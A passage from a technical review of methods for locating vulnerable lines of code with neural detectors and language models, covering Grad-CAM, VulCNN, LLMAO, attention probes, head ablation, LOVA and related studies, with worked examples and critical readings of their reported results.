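The ranking of the systems also changes between studies. LineVD beats LineVul on Top-5 accuracy in Weng and colleagues' test, by 80.7% to 60.6%, but loses in Chen and colleagues', by 23.5% to 38.6%. Different labels are a plausible cause. Chen and colleagues report 44,603 vulnerable lines in their data, which matches the count in BigVul's original labels. Those labels mark the lines that a patch deleted or modified. Hin and Chen, and Weng and colleagues, also count lines that depend on added code. The narrower rule leaves every method fewer lines to find, and it would hurt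 LineVD more than LineVul if many of LineVD's hits were function signatures. Other differences in the set-ups could also explain the reversal, and none of these studies scored one trained model under both rules.

Chen and colleagues' own system trains a shared encoder to predict both the vulnerability type and the vulnerable lines. To make the model depend less on particular variable and function names, training adds small changes to the names' vectors, chosen to hinder the model. With CodeBERT as the encoder, the system's Top-5 accuracy is 60.5%, compared with 51.7% without these changes and 28.8% for a single-task model. The last comparison is hard to interpret because they describe the single-task model as trained only on vulnerability types. If so, the increase from 28.8% to 51.7% may come from the line labels and be weak evidence that combining the two tasks helps.

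MatsVD may score highly on BigVul partly because it learns how the lines were labelled. If the labelled lines in its test set were only as reliable as the function labels in Croft and colleagues' audit, at most 54 of every 100 would mark a real flaw. MatsVD finds 81 of every 100, so at least 27 of the lines it finds would not be vulnerable. A model can only reproduce that many wrong labels if they follow a pattern. The labelling rule creates one by marking groups of lines that are connected in the PDG, which MatsVD receives as input.

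## Hidden activations: Grad-CAM, LLMAO and heads that respond to safe code

Attention and gradient rankings score a detector's input tokens, and LineVD and MatsVD learn to label statements directly. Other methods use a detector's hidden activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. Some weight these activations by gradients to score each line. Others train a small classifier on them, or test which parts of the network change the verdict.

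### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are mostly used to classify images. A CNN slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM uses the maps from the last convolutional layer because that layer's filters respond to whole objects or large parts of them, and the maps still record where the objects are.

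```
α_k  = (1/Z) Σ_i ∂y/∂A_k[i]
L[i] = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_k[i])
```

Here y is the network's score for one class, A_k is the feature map of filter k, i is a position and Z is the number of positions. The weight α_k is the average gradient over the map, which estimates how much the class score depends on that filter. The heat map L is the sum of the weighted feature maps, with a ReLU that sets negative totals to zero. For example, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog may lower the score for "cat", and the ReLU removes it from the "cat" heat map.

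On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a box drawn around the brightest area of the Grad-CAM heatmap gave the wrong location or class for 56.5% of the images, compared with 61.1% for saliency. The network's classification mistakes account for 30 percentage points of each figure.

### VulCNN: a function as an image

*VulCNN* (Wu, Zou et al., 2022) turns C and C++ functions into images and classifies them with a CNN. It deletes the comments, renames variables and functions to `VAR1`, `FUN1` and so on, and extracts the PDG. A sentence-embedding model then converts each statement into a 128-number vector, which becomes one row of the image. Each of the image's three colour channels contains these rows, with each row multiplied by a measure of how central its statement is in the PDG. The measure differs between channels, and one example is the statement's number of edges divided by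 the number of other nodes.

The image always has 100 rows. `set_name` would fill five and leave the rest at zero, while a function with more than 100 statements loses everything after the hundredth. Each statement gets one row whatever its length, so this design avoids summing over tokens, which favours long lines.

The filters are as wide as the image and 1 to 10 rows high, so each feature map is one-dimensional and each of its values covers 1 to 10 consecutive statements. VulCNN keeps the largest value in each map (max pooling) and classifies the function from these 320 numbers.

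This invented example applies Grad-CAM to `set_name` with two filters that are one row high. The classifier multiplies the largest value of filter 1 by 5 and the largest value of filter 2 by −2.5. The gradient is therefore 5 at line 3, where filter 1's map peaks, −2.5 at line 1, where filter 2's map peaks, and 0 everywhere else. Averaging each filter's gradient over the five lines gives weights of 1 and −0.5.

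| Line | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 `int set_name(...) {` | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 `char *dst = u->name;` | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 `memcpy(dst, src, len);` | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 `u->name_len = len;` | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 5 `return 0;` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The `memcpy` line is correctly the brightest. Line 2 also gets some colour, even though max pooling discarded both of its values and it had no effect on the verdict. Wu and colleagues use Grad-CAM++, a later version that replaces the plain average with a weighted average of the positive gradients. Grad-CAM++ still applies a single weight to each feature map, so it can also colour discarded lines.

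With taller filters, each value has to be spread over several lines, and the paper does not explain how VulCNN does this or how it combines the ten filter heights. It shows the result for a single function, a buffer overflow in which `strncat` appends too much data to a 50-byte array. The `strncat` line is the reddest, which the PDG weighting alone does not explain, because another line has more edges (5, compared with 4 for `strncat`).

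One example is weak evidence of accuracy, and this one is easy. It comes from a collection of synthetic test programs that supplies 12,303 of the 13,687 vulnerable functions in the dataset. The original function is named `bad` and has a comment pointing out the flaw, but VulCNN's clean-up removes both. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) later measured how many vulnerable lines Grad-CAM finds when applied to graph-based detectors.

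### LLMAO: a small network on frozen hidden states

*Large Language Models for Test-Free Fault Localization* (Yang, Le Goues and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMAO, a system that uses the hidden activations, or hidden states, of CodeGen, a language model that writes code and comes in sizes up to 16 billion parameters. CodeGen predicts code from left to right, so its hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. At the end of line 3 of `set_name`, the state can include information about lines 1 to 3 but not about line 4.

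LLMAO scores the lines in four steps:

1. Run CodeGen on the code and keep its final hidden state at each newline character, which gives one vector per line.
2. Shrink each vector to 512 numbers with a learned matrix.
3. Pass the vectors through two new transformer layers, called an adapter, in which every line can also take information from later lines.
4. Convert each line's vector into a probability that the line is faulty.

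CodeGen's own weights stay frozen. Yang and colleagues train only the later steps, on line labels taken from the statements that each fix changed. They trained and tested on three datasets separately, splitting each into ten parts and testing on each part in turn:

| Dataset | Faults | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J (Java bugs) | 395 | 22.3% | 37.7% | 46.3% |
| BugsInPy (Python bugs) | 493 | 10.3% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
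| Devign (C vulnerabilities) | 5,260 | 28.1% | 39.0% | 60.3% |

On Defects4J, the best earlier system, TRANSFER-FL, had a Top-5 accuracy of 40.5% and needed test cases that trigger the bug. On Devign, LLMAO's Top-1 and Top-5 accuracies are well above the 8% and 34% that random ordering would give for a 40-line function with three labelled lines. In a function from the QEMU emulator with five labelled lines, LLMAO flags five lines, three of them correctly. The other two declare variables that the faulty lines use.

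Most of this performance comes from the pre-trained hidden states. Without CodeGen, a network trained from scratch on Defects4J had a Top-5 accuracy of 7.6%. A single linear layer on CodeGen's states reached 21.5%, and the adapter raised this to 46.3%. A smaller version of CodeGen, with 350 million parameters, reached only 31.9%.

The test is easier than a reviewer's task, however, because every input contains a fault. Yang and colleagues also cut files longer than 128 lines into windows chosen to cover the faulty lines. Their reported line totals for the three datasets are multiples of 128, so the evaluation probably used these windows too. If so, LLMAO only had to rank the lines of a window already known to contain the fault. Other researchers later used LLMAO as a baseline for methods that find lines without interpreting a classifier.

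### A probe that needs only function labels

LLMAO needs line labels for training, but the Bug Attention Probe in *Where's the Bug?* (Stein, Wayne and colleagues, 2025) needs only labels for whether each program is buggy. A probe is a small classifier that takes a frozen model's hidden states as input. This one is a single transformer layer on top of a Llama 3 model, and it predicts whether the program is buggy from its output at the last token. To rank the lines, Stein, Wayne and colleagues average the last token's attention weights on the other tokens over the heads, then add them up for each line.

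The method resembles LineVul's, but LineVul uses attention from the first layer, while the probe's weights directly determine what reaches the final classifier. A token can still have a high weight without mattering itself, because its hidden state already includes information from earlier tokens. For example, the weight of a closing bracket could reflect the `memcpy` call before it. Summing over tokens also favours long lines again.

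On eight datasets in Java, Python and C, the probe ranked a faulty line first in 35% of cases on average. The datasets range from real bugs to Juliet, a collection of synthetic vulnerable programs in which Stein and colleagues renamed variables and removed comments that would reveal the flaw. Program length affects this average. A random choice finds a single faulty line 11% of the time in one dataset, whose programs have about nine lines, but 2% of the time in Juliet's C programs, which average 45 lines.

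### Heads that respond to safe code

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, investigated which parts of a language model determine whether it classifies C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. They used Gemma-2-2b without fine-tuning, a general-purpose model with 26 layers and eight attention heads per layer. Their data were 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul.

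To rank the heads, they compared the functions that the model correctly called vulnerable (TP) with those it correctly called safe (TN):

```
I_h = (m_TP − m_TN) + 0.5 · (H_TN − H_TP)
```

For each group, m is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and H is the average entropy of its weights, which is low when the head concentrates on a few tokens. If a head's largest weight averages 0.6 in safe code and 0.3 in vulnerable code, with entropies of 1.0 and 1.4, its score is −0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.5. A negative score means the head is more concentrated in safe code.

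The five scores largest in magnitude are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.49. The top head, in layer 5, concentrates its attention on particular tokens in safe functions and spreads it thinly in vulnerable ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues call such heads safety detectors. In their account, the heads respond to safe patterns such as bounds checks, and the model classifies a function as vulnerable when they detect none.

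Function length could produce the same scores, because entropy grows with the number of tokens and the formula doesn't correct for length. A useless head that spreads its attention evenly has an entropy of ln 100 = 4.6 over 100 tokens and ln 400 = 6.0 over 400. If the vulnerable functions were four times as long as the safe ones, this head would score about −0.7, lower than any head in the study. The vulnerable functions probably were longer, since they produced three to five times as many active units in the middle layers. Those counts presumably add up over all the tokens of a function, because some reach 220,000.

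The researchers also switched off parts of the model and tested it on functions it had classified correctly:

| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

They chose the 20 neurons whose average activation on vulnerable functions most exceeded their average on safe ones. They report no comparison with 20 random neurons.

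The last row is a problem for the safety-detector account. Removing head 2 in layer 0, one of the five top-ranked heads, left almost all safe functions correctly classified but changed the prediction for more than a third of the vulnerable ones to "safe". If the model predicts "vulnerable" when these heads detect no sign of safe code, removing one should instead make it classify more safe functions as vulnerable.

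The paper describes the model's default verdict as "vulnerable" in one passage and as neutral or "safe" in another. The percentages suggest that it is "safe". They are consistent with a test set of 83 vulnerable and about 222 safe functions. If these are all the functions that the intact model classified correctly, it correctly identified only 35% of the vulnerable functions but 94% of the safe ones. Damaging almost any important part of a model that leans this far towards "safe" could remove its "vulnerable" verdicts.

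Al Atiiq and colleagues also used activation patching, which replaces or shifts a model's activations using those from other inputs. Adding the average activations of safe functions to vulnerable ones changed the verdict in just over 45% of cases at layer 14, the highest rate of any layer, and in fewer than 20% at layers 0 to 9. The method shows which layers most affect the verdict but doesn't locate the vulnerable lines of code.

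### A missing check has no tokens

Localisation is harder with any detector that responds to safe patterns, whether or not Gemma is one. Many vulnerabilities consist of a missing check, and attribution can only score tokens that are present.

Before the fix, `set_name` has no length check for a head that responds to length checks to attend to, but the head's attention weights must still add up to 1. In the table, they are spread evenly over the 51 tokens before the fix, and 80% of the weight goes to the new check after it. The last two columns instead score each line by how much the output of a simple rule falls when that line is deleted. The rule outputs 1 if a function copies a variable number of bytes without a length check and 0 otherwise.

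| Line | Head, before the fix | Head, after the fix | Rule, before the fix | Rule, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `int set_name(...) {` | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| `char *dst = u->name;` | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| `if (len > sizeof(u->name))` | – | 0.80 | – | −1 |
| `return -EINVAL;` | – | 0.01 | – | 0 |
| `memcpy(dst, src, len);` | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| `u->name_len = len;` | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
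| `return 0;` | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| `}` | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The head gives a clear result only on the fixed code, which no longer has the vulnerability to locate. Before the fix, it just ranks by length, with the signature first. The rule does better because it combines the missing check with the copy, which is present. Deleting the `memcpy` line changes the rule's output, so that line gets the whole score. After the fix, the rule gives the check a negative score, which Grad-CAM's ReLU would remove from the map for "vulnerable".

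A detector can therefore locate a missing check if its internal computation links the absence to a particular statement, which hidden states make possible. By the end of line 3, CodeGen has processed everything that could have limited `len` before the copy, so the hidden state there could encode the absence of a limit. Yang and colleagues give a similar example from a Java library, where a method fails because no code checks whether a string is null. LLMAO ranks the line that uses the string as the fourth most suspicious in the file. Its training labels are of little use for such cases, though, because a patch like the one for `set_name` changes no existing line.

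A detector that relies on safe patterns would also be easy to mislead. Al Atiiq and colleagues warn that an attacker could add checks that do nothing. In `set_name`, `if (len < 0) return -EINVAL;` would be such a check, because `len` is unsigned and can never be negative.

### Comparing a function with its fix

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, tested how much eight code models' hidden states reveal about missing checks and other flaws. They used pairs of C functions, each consisting of a vulnerable version and its fix, with 1,618 pairs in the main dataset. They averaged the hidden states of each group and took the direction from the fixed average to the vulnerable one:

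```
d = (mean of vulnerable − mean of fixed) / length of that difference
```

In 87% to 88% of the held-out pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along d than its fix. But a linear probe that classified single functions had an AUC of at most 0.648. The same kind of probe distinguished types of vulnerability with a median AUC of 0.877.

These results are compatible because functions differ from each other far more than a function differs from its fixed version. Suppose `set_name` is at 3.1 along d before its fix and 2.9 after, and another function is at 1.4 before its fix and 1.1 after. The vulnerable version is higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to flag both vulnerable versions also flags the fixed `set_name`.

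If many fixes insert a check, the direction may partly reflect an additional `if` or a longer function instead of risk. A direction learned from memory-safety fixes also ordered most pairs from other families of vulnerability correctly, which could happen whether it measures risk or these changes in the code.

A reviewer has no fixed version to compare with, but could create candidates by inserting a check before each statement in turn, then measure how far each insertion moves the function along d. This would score places where code could be missing, which no attribution over existing tokens can do. Melo and colleagues compare whole functions and do not rank lines.

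### Other probes and sparse autoencoders

Most recent work on hidden activations also gives results only for whole functions or parts of the model, not for statements or tokens. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that linear probes detect vulnerable code better in larger models. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) trains a probe on every layer and head for each type of vulnerability. It then switches off the 256 highest-ranked heads one at a time and measures the change in the model's preference for safe over vulnerable code. The work closest to LLMAO is a thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), which trains probes on final-layer states to predict which tokens and lines of generated code are wrong.

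A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts a hidden state into a much longer vector of numbers, called features, only a few of which are nonzero. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable property of the code. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) trains simple classifiers such as random forests on these features to detect buggy functions. *SAGE* (2026) uses an SAE to separate a weak vulnerability signal from stronger ones such as syntax. According to *SAGE*, an SAE tends to drop faint, rare signals because it learns to reconstruct the hidden state.

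An SAE feature has a value at every token, so summing its values over each line would rank the lines. The ranking would still favor long lines and have the same problem with missing code, unless the feature responded to the unprotected statement itself.

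## LOVA: measuring how a language model's attention changes line by line

LOVA measures how the attention of a general language model such as Llama changes when the prompt points to each line in turn. LineVul, by contrast, takes its attention weights from a model fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. Yue Li, Xiao Li and colleagues introduced LOVA in *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Localization* (2024), which they retitled *If LLMs Would Just Look* in a 2025 revision. A journal version followed in 2026.

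### Asking a model for the vulnerable line

The simplest way to locate a vulnerability with a language model is to paste in the code and ask which lines are vulnerable. Yue Li and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its Top-1 accuracy fell as the code got longer, to below 5% for code over 300 lines. That is still better than chance, since a line picked at random from a 300-line file with five labelled lines would be correct 1.7% of the time.

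One example in the LOVA paper is a C++ function that allocates `len * sizeof(cairo_glyph_t)` bytes without checking whether the multiplication overflows. If `len` is large enough, the product wraps round to a small number and the buffer is too short for the data. When given the whole file, the model found this line in two of ten attempts.

LOVA is based on the suspicion that a language model can recognise a vulnerability but overlooks it in a long input, just as a student who knows all the answers may make slips in a long exam. The student would correct them if made to check every answer, so LOVA makes the model check every line.

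### An injected flaw at line 70

They first tested the idea on one program. They injected a vulnerability at line 70 of a version that had none, then asked the model for the vulnerable lines. It named lines 18, 82 and 92, all wrong. These three lines received more attention than the others, while line 70 received little.

They then added an instruction to pay attention to line 70. Attention on that line rose sharply, and the model now identified the flaw. With the same instruction on the safe version, attention rose only a little, and the model did not report line 70 as vulnerable.

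This result is encouraging, but it covers one line in one program. The experiment also compares the same line with and without a flaw, whereas LOVA has to compare different lines of the same program. Pointing to a `memcpy` call might raise attention more than pointing to `return 0;`, even if the call is safe.

Yue Li and colleagues also warn that telling a model where to focus can make it report a harmless line as vulnerable. LOVA largely avoids this problem because it uses only the attention weights, not the model's answer.

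### From prompts to line scores

LOVA scores the lines of a program in five steps:

1. Number the lines and write a base prompt that asks for vulnerabilities. Then write one more prompt per line, with an instruction such as "Pay attention to line 8. Check whether there are vulnerabilities in it."
2. Run the model on every prompt, without generating an answer, and record its attention weights.
3. Reduce the weights for each prompt to one number per line and layer.
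4. Subtract the base prompt's numbers from those of each other prompt.
5. Pass the differences to a small classifier, which gives every line a probability of being vulnerable.

The prompts refer to a line by its number because the model may miss a comment such as `//Pay attention to this` in 200 lines of code.

The third step is necessary because the raw attention weights are too many to compare. For 1,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads there are about a billion, half of them zero because a token cannot attend to later tokens. LOVA keeps only the weights of the prompt's last token, from which the model would start its answer. It adds them up over the heads and over the tokens of each line, but keeps the layers separate:

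```
A[line, layer] = Σ_h Σ_j (weight of the last token on token j in head h)
D[line, layer] = A[line, layer] with the pointer − A[line, layer] without it
```

Here j runs over the tokens on the line. LOVA uses every layer because, according to its developers, lower layers capture syntax and higher layers capture the meaning of the code. It then keeps only the rows of D for the line in question and for the instruction, where the developers saw the clearest contrast between vulnerable and harmless lines. With a two-line instruction and 32 layers, each line of code gets 3 × 32 = 96 numbers.

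The classifier is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence forwards and backwards. It receives the numbers for all the lines in order, so it can recognise a line whose numbers differ from its neighbours'. LOVA ranks the lines by the classifier's scores and labels those scoring above 0.5 as vulnerable.

Yue Li and colleagues call the classifier language-aware because attention patterns differ between programming languages, but its input does not identify the language. The adaptation seems to come from training a new classifier for each dataset, each of which contains only one language.

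Here are the differences for `set_name`, with invented numbers for a single layer. In the base prompt, the instruction receives 19.2 of the layer's total attention of 32 (1 for each head), and the code receives the other 12.8.

| Line | Attention, base prompt | Attention, prompt pointing to this line | Difference | Change on the instruction | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 `int set_name(...) {` | 6.0 | 6.4 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.08 |
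| 2 `char *dst = u->name;` | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| 3 `memcpy(dst, src, len);` | 2.5 | 4.6 | +2.1 | −1.7 | 0.81 |
| 4 `u->name_len = len;` | 1.8 | 2.6 | +0.8 | −0.5 | 0.32 |
| 5 `return 0;` | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| 6 `}` | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.04 |

In the base prompt, the signature ranks first because it has the most tokens. Its attention barely changes when the prompt points to it, so it drops to joint fourth when lines are ranked by difference, and the `memcpy` line ranks first. Line 3 is also the only one whose score exceeds 0.5.

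Subtraction removes a line's usual share of attention but may not fully remove the effect of its length. If pointing to a line raised the attention on each of its tokens by 0.1, the 21-token signature would gain 2.1 and the 10-token `memcpy` line only 1.0.

Subtraction matters even more in models like Llama. Stein and colleagues tested WELL, a method that fine-tunes a model to detect bugs and then ranks lines by attention in its last layer. With CodeBERT, WELL averaged 22.6% Top-1 accuracy on eight datasets. With Llama-3.2-11B, it almost always chose the first line of code and scored 6.7%, below the 8.7% for random choice. If the first line receives a lot of attention in every prompt, subtracting the base prompt cancels most of it.

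In the published example, the code comes before the instruction. Llama processes text from left to right, so the instruction cannot change the vectors of the code tokens, which are identical in all the prompts. LOVA therefore measures how attention from the end of the prompt to these vectors differs between prompts.

This design may suit vulnerabilities caused by missing checks. The last token comes after the whole function, so the model could connect the unchecked `len` with the copy when prompted about line 3.

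### Results on seven datasets

Yue Li and colleagues tested LOVA on 1,000 functions from BigVul, on five datasets of methods and files from CVEFixes, and on SmartFix. CVEFixes collects vulnerabilities and their fixes in several languages, and SmartFix contains smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) written in Solidity. Li and colleagues left out inputs of more than 4,000 tokens. Every remaining input contains a vulnerability, so the tests don't measure whether LOVA can tell if code is vulnerable.

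The LOVA paper compares the method with four other ways of getting an answer from the same model. The first asks directly for the vulnerable lines ten times and combines the answers. The second, chain-of-thought prompting, shows the model worked examples and lets it reason before answering. Mixture-of-Agents makes the model evaluate several of its own outputs, and rStar searches for lines of reasoning that agree with each other.

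The table gives scores in percent. The column for flagging every line as vulnerable gives an approximate F1 computed from the average numbers of lines and labelled lines. These values do not come from the study. For BigVul, with 4 labelled lines in 60, the F1 is 2 × 4 / (60 + 4) = 12.5%.

| Dataset | Average lines (labelled) | F1, flagging every line | F1, direct question | F1, chain of thought | F1, LOVA | Top-1, direct question | Top-1, LOVA |
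|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, C/C++ functions | 60 (4) | 12.5 | 13.1 | 9.0 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 24.5 |
| CVEFixes, Java methods | 23 (3) | 23 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 56.2 |
| CVEFixes, Python functions | 29 (4) | 24 | 21.4 | 17.9 | 31.0 | 35.4 | 40.8 |
| CVEFixes, C files | 230 (5) | 4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.5 | 5.1 | 35.8 |
| CVEFixes, Java files | 168 (7) | 8 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 21.3 | 10.8 | 36.2 |
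| CVEFixes, Python files | 203 (6) | 6 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 18.1 | 13.2 | 19.6 |
| SmartFix, Solidity contracts | 119 (1) | 2 | 5.5 | 35.1 | 80.0 | 25.8 | 81.3 |

LOVA has the highest F1 and Top-1 accuracy on every dataset. But on six of the seven, asking the model directly gets about the same F1 as flagging every line, so it is easy to beat by a large ratio. On BigVul, the direct question's precision of 7.8% and recall of 43.4% imply that the model named roughly 22 lines per function, more than a third of the code.

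The F1 gain of up to 5.3 times in the abstract compares LOVA with the weakest baseline on C files, chain-of-thought prompting (15.5% against 2.9%). LOVA's F1 there is 2.6 times that of the best baseline, rStar, which scores 6.0%. On BigVul, LOVA's F1 is 19.5%, 1.4 times the 13.9% of the best baseline, Mixture-of-Agents.

The abstract also reports a gain of up to 14.6 times on smart contracts, where F1 rises from 5.5% to 80.0%. The gain over chain-of-thought prompting, which scores 35.1%, is 2.3 times. An F1 of 80.0% is high, but SmartFix covers only five types of vulnerability, and some of them are easy to recognise. For example, a text search could find misuse of `tx.origin`. Yue Li and colleagues give the same reason for the good result of chain-of-thought prompting.

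On BigVul, LOVA has a precision of 37.6% and a recall of 13.2%. It flags about 1.4 lines per function and finds about one labelled line in every two functions. A lower threshold would probably raise recall, because a classifier trained on data where only 7% of lines are vulnerable rarely gives a probability above 0.5. Choosing the threshold on validation data, as in LineVD, might improve LOVA's F1.

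LOVA's advantage in Top-1 accuracy depends on code length. On BigVul's functions, LOVA ranks a labelled line first in 24.5% of cases and chain-of-thought prompting in 23.0%, a difference of 15 functions in 1,000 that could be due to chance. On C files, LOVA leads 35.8% to 7.3%. Both kinds of prompting fall below 10% accuracy on code longer than 80 lines, while LOVA's accuracy stays roughly level.

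LOVA does better on the C files in CVEFixes than on the much shorter functions in BigVul. This is surprising, since a random choice would do about three times worse on the files. The datasets come from different sources, so differences in labeling could explain the result. Another possible explanation is that CVEFixes contains several versions of the same file, fixed at different times, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and the test data. A split by project would rule this out, but the study does not include one.

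The results are similar with two other open models:

| Model | BigVul: F1, LOVA | BigVul: Top-1, direct question | BigVul: Top-1, LOVA | C files: F1, LOVA | C files: Top-1, direct question | C files: Top-1, LOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.6 | 24.5 | 15.5 | 5.1 | 35.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.0 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 14.0 | 6.5 | 32.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 17.0 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 29.0 |

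Top-1 accuracy on BigVul rises by half a point with Mistral and Phi. The gain on C files is at least 24 points for every model.

### How much the classifier does

Unlike the prompting methods, LOVA's classifier learns from line labels. On BigVul, it trains on 800 labelled functions in each round of five-fold cross-validation. Yue Li and colleagues present LOVA as evidence that attention reveals vulnerable lines, but some of its advantage could come from learning which kinds of lines the dataset tends to label.

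The change in attention may depend on whether a line is blank, a comment or a long call, so the classifier's inputs could reflect the kind of line but not whether it is flawed. The classifier also reads the lines in order, so it can learn where in a file the labelled lines usually are.

In the ablation study, they changed one component at a time:

| Variant | F1, BigVul | Top-1, BigVul | F1, C files | Top-1, C files |
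|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOVA | 19.5 | 24.5 | 15.5 | 35.8 |
| Markers in the code instead of line numbers | 17.6 | 22.3 | 14.3 | 30.2 |
| Average pooling to reduce the attention weights | 15.0 | 21.1 | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Simple feed-forward classifier instead of the LSTM | 18.0 | 22.7 | 14.2 | 32.0 |

LOVA's performance depends most on how it reduces the attention weights. Using average pooling to reduce them to a fixed-length vector cuts F1 on C files by more than half. The feed-forward classifier, which scores each line without seeing the others, loses only about 1.5 points of F1, so most of the performance does not come from comparing neighbouring lines.

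All four variants still train on line labels, so the ablation cannot separate the contribution of attention from that of training. Yue Li and colleagues mention a version without training, which adds up the attention changes to get a suspicion score, but they give no results for it. Three other controls would help:

- Train the same classifier on only the length and position of each line. Its score would show how much LOVA gains from regularities in the labels.
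- Replace the question about vulnerabilities with an irrelevant one, such as whether the line contains a spelling mistake. If accuracy stayed the same, the signal would not depend on the model's knowledge of security.
- Run LOVA on the fixed version of each function. If the `memcpy` line of `set_name` still scored 0.81 after the fix, the classifier would be reacting to copies in general.

LOVA assumes that vulnerable lines attract more attention, but the heads that Al Atiiq and colleagues ranked highest in Gemma respond more strongly to safe code. Adding up all the heads mixes those that respond more to vulnerable code with those that respond more to safe code. The classifier can learn to use a fall in attention as well as a rise, so LOVA may work even if its assumption is wrong.

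If line labels are available, one can also fine-tune the language model on them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Vulnerability Localization with Large Language Models*, did this on 10,811 vulnerable functions derived from BigVul. They trained CodeLlama-7B to label each statement from the hidden state of its last token. The fine-tuned model had an F1 of 82.0%, compared with 18.8% when they only prompted CodeLlama-7B. GPT-4 without fine-tuning had a precision of 31.9% and a recall of 10.6%, not far from LOVA's 37.6% and 13.2%.

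Yue Li and colleagues cite this study but do not compare LOVA with a fine-tuned model. The two studies' figures come from different subsets of BigVul, and Zhang and colleagues trained on about ten times as many functions. Still, fine-tuning raised F1 by 63 points over prompting, while LOVA raised it by 6. Part of the 82.0% may reflect patterns in BigVul's labels, since CodeLlama's recall fell from 75.7% to 54.8% on projects outside its training data.

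Fine-tuning did much worse with little data. On Solidity functions from professional audits, CodeLlama-7B fine-tuned on 1,095 examples had an F1 of 20.7%, below the 24.0% it reached by prompting alone. LOVA's classifier reached 80.0% on SmartFix after training on about 280 contracts. The audit data are probably much harder, but LOVA may have an advantage where labels are scarce, because it trains only a small network. Comparing the two methods on the same small dataset would show whether it does.

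### Costs and access

LOVA runs the model once per line, plus once for the base prompt. That makes 61 runs for an average BigVul function and 231 for an average C file. Each prompt contains the whole program, so the total number of tokens grows with the square of the program's length. At ten tokens per line, the total is about 37,000 tokens for the function and 530,000 for the file.

A program could avoid most of this work because every prompt begins with the same code. The model could process the code once, store the intermediate results and then run only the short instruction for each line. Yue Li and colleagues do not mention this and report no running times. Even with this shortcut, LOVA would need hundreds of short runs for a long file, while a fine-tuned model scores all the lines in one run.

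LOVA also requires the model's attention weights, which the providers of closed models such as GPT-4 do not supply. It therefore works only with models that users can run themselves, and the largest one in the study has 8 billion parameters. Larger models might locate more flaws when asked directly, in which case LOVA would improve on them less. The fall below 5% that motivated the method was measured on one small model from 2024.

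### Tests by other researchers

Independent tests of LOVA are scarce. *From Trace to Line* (2025) lists it among recent methods for finding vulnerable lines. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CTX-Coder*, ran it with Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline for their detector and found an F1 of 15.4%. Its F1 fell from 23.8% on code of fewer than 150 lines to 7.6% on code of 300 lines or more. The same Llama model had an F1 of 57.9% after fine-tuning.

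The low scores that Wang and colleagues report for LOVA do not contradict its original results on locating lines, because they tested a different task. The systems had to name the type of vulnerability in a function, and a detection counted as correct only if the type was right. LOVA outputs line scores, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they turned these scores into types. They also classify LOVA as a method that cannot be trained, although its last step is a trained classifier.

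Stein and colleagues' experiments on Java bugs are closer to LOVA's task. Every method whose results they broke down by code length, including their own probe, did little better than chance on code of 60 lines or more. They did not test LOVA, whose Top-1 accuracy of 35.8% on C files averaging 230 lines would be a striking exception.

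## Ten explanation methods tested on seven detectors

Most of the results so far come from applying a method to one or two detectors, so a good score may reflect the detector as much as the method. *Beyond Fidelity*, by Cheng and colleagues, is the broadest test of whether methods work across detectors. It applied ten explanation methods to seven detectors.

### Detectors, methods and data

Four of the detectors read graphs and three read sequences of tokens:

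| Detector | Input | Network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWuKong | PDG of a slice | Graph convolutional network |
| IVDetect | PDG of a function | Graph convolutional network |
| Reveal | Syntax tree, control flow and PDG of a function | Gated graph network |
| Devign | Syntax tree, control flow, data dependences and token order of a function | Gated graph network |
| TokenLSTM | Tokens of a function | Recurrent network |
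| VulDeePecker | Tokens of a slice | Recurrent network |
| SySeVR | Tokens of a slice | Recurrent network |

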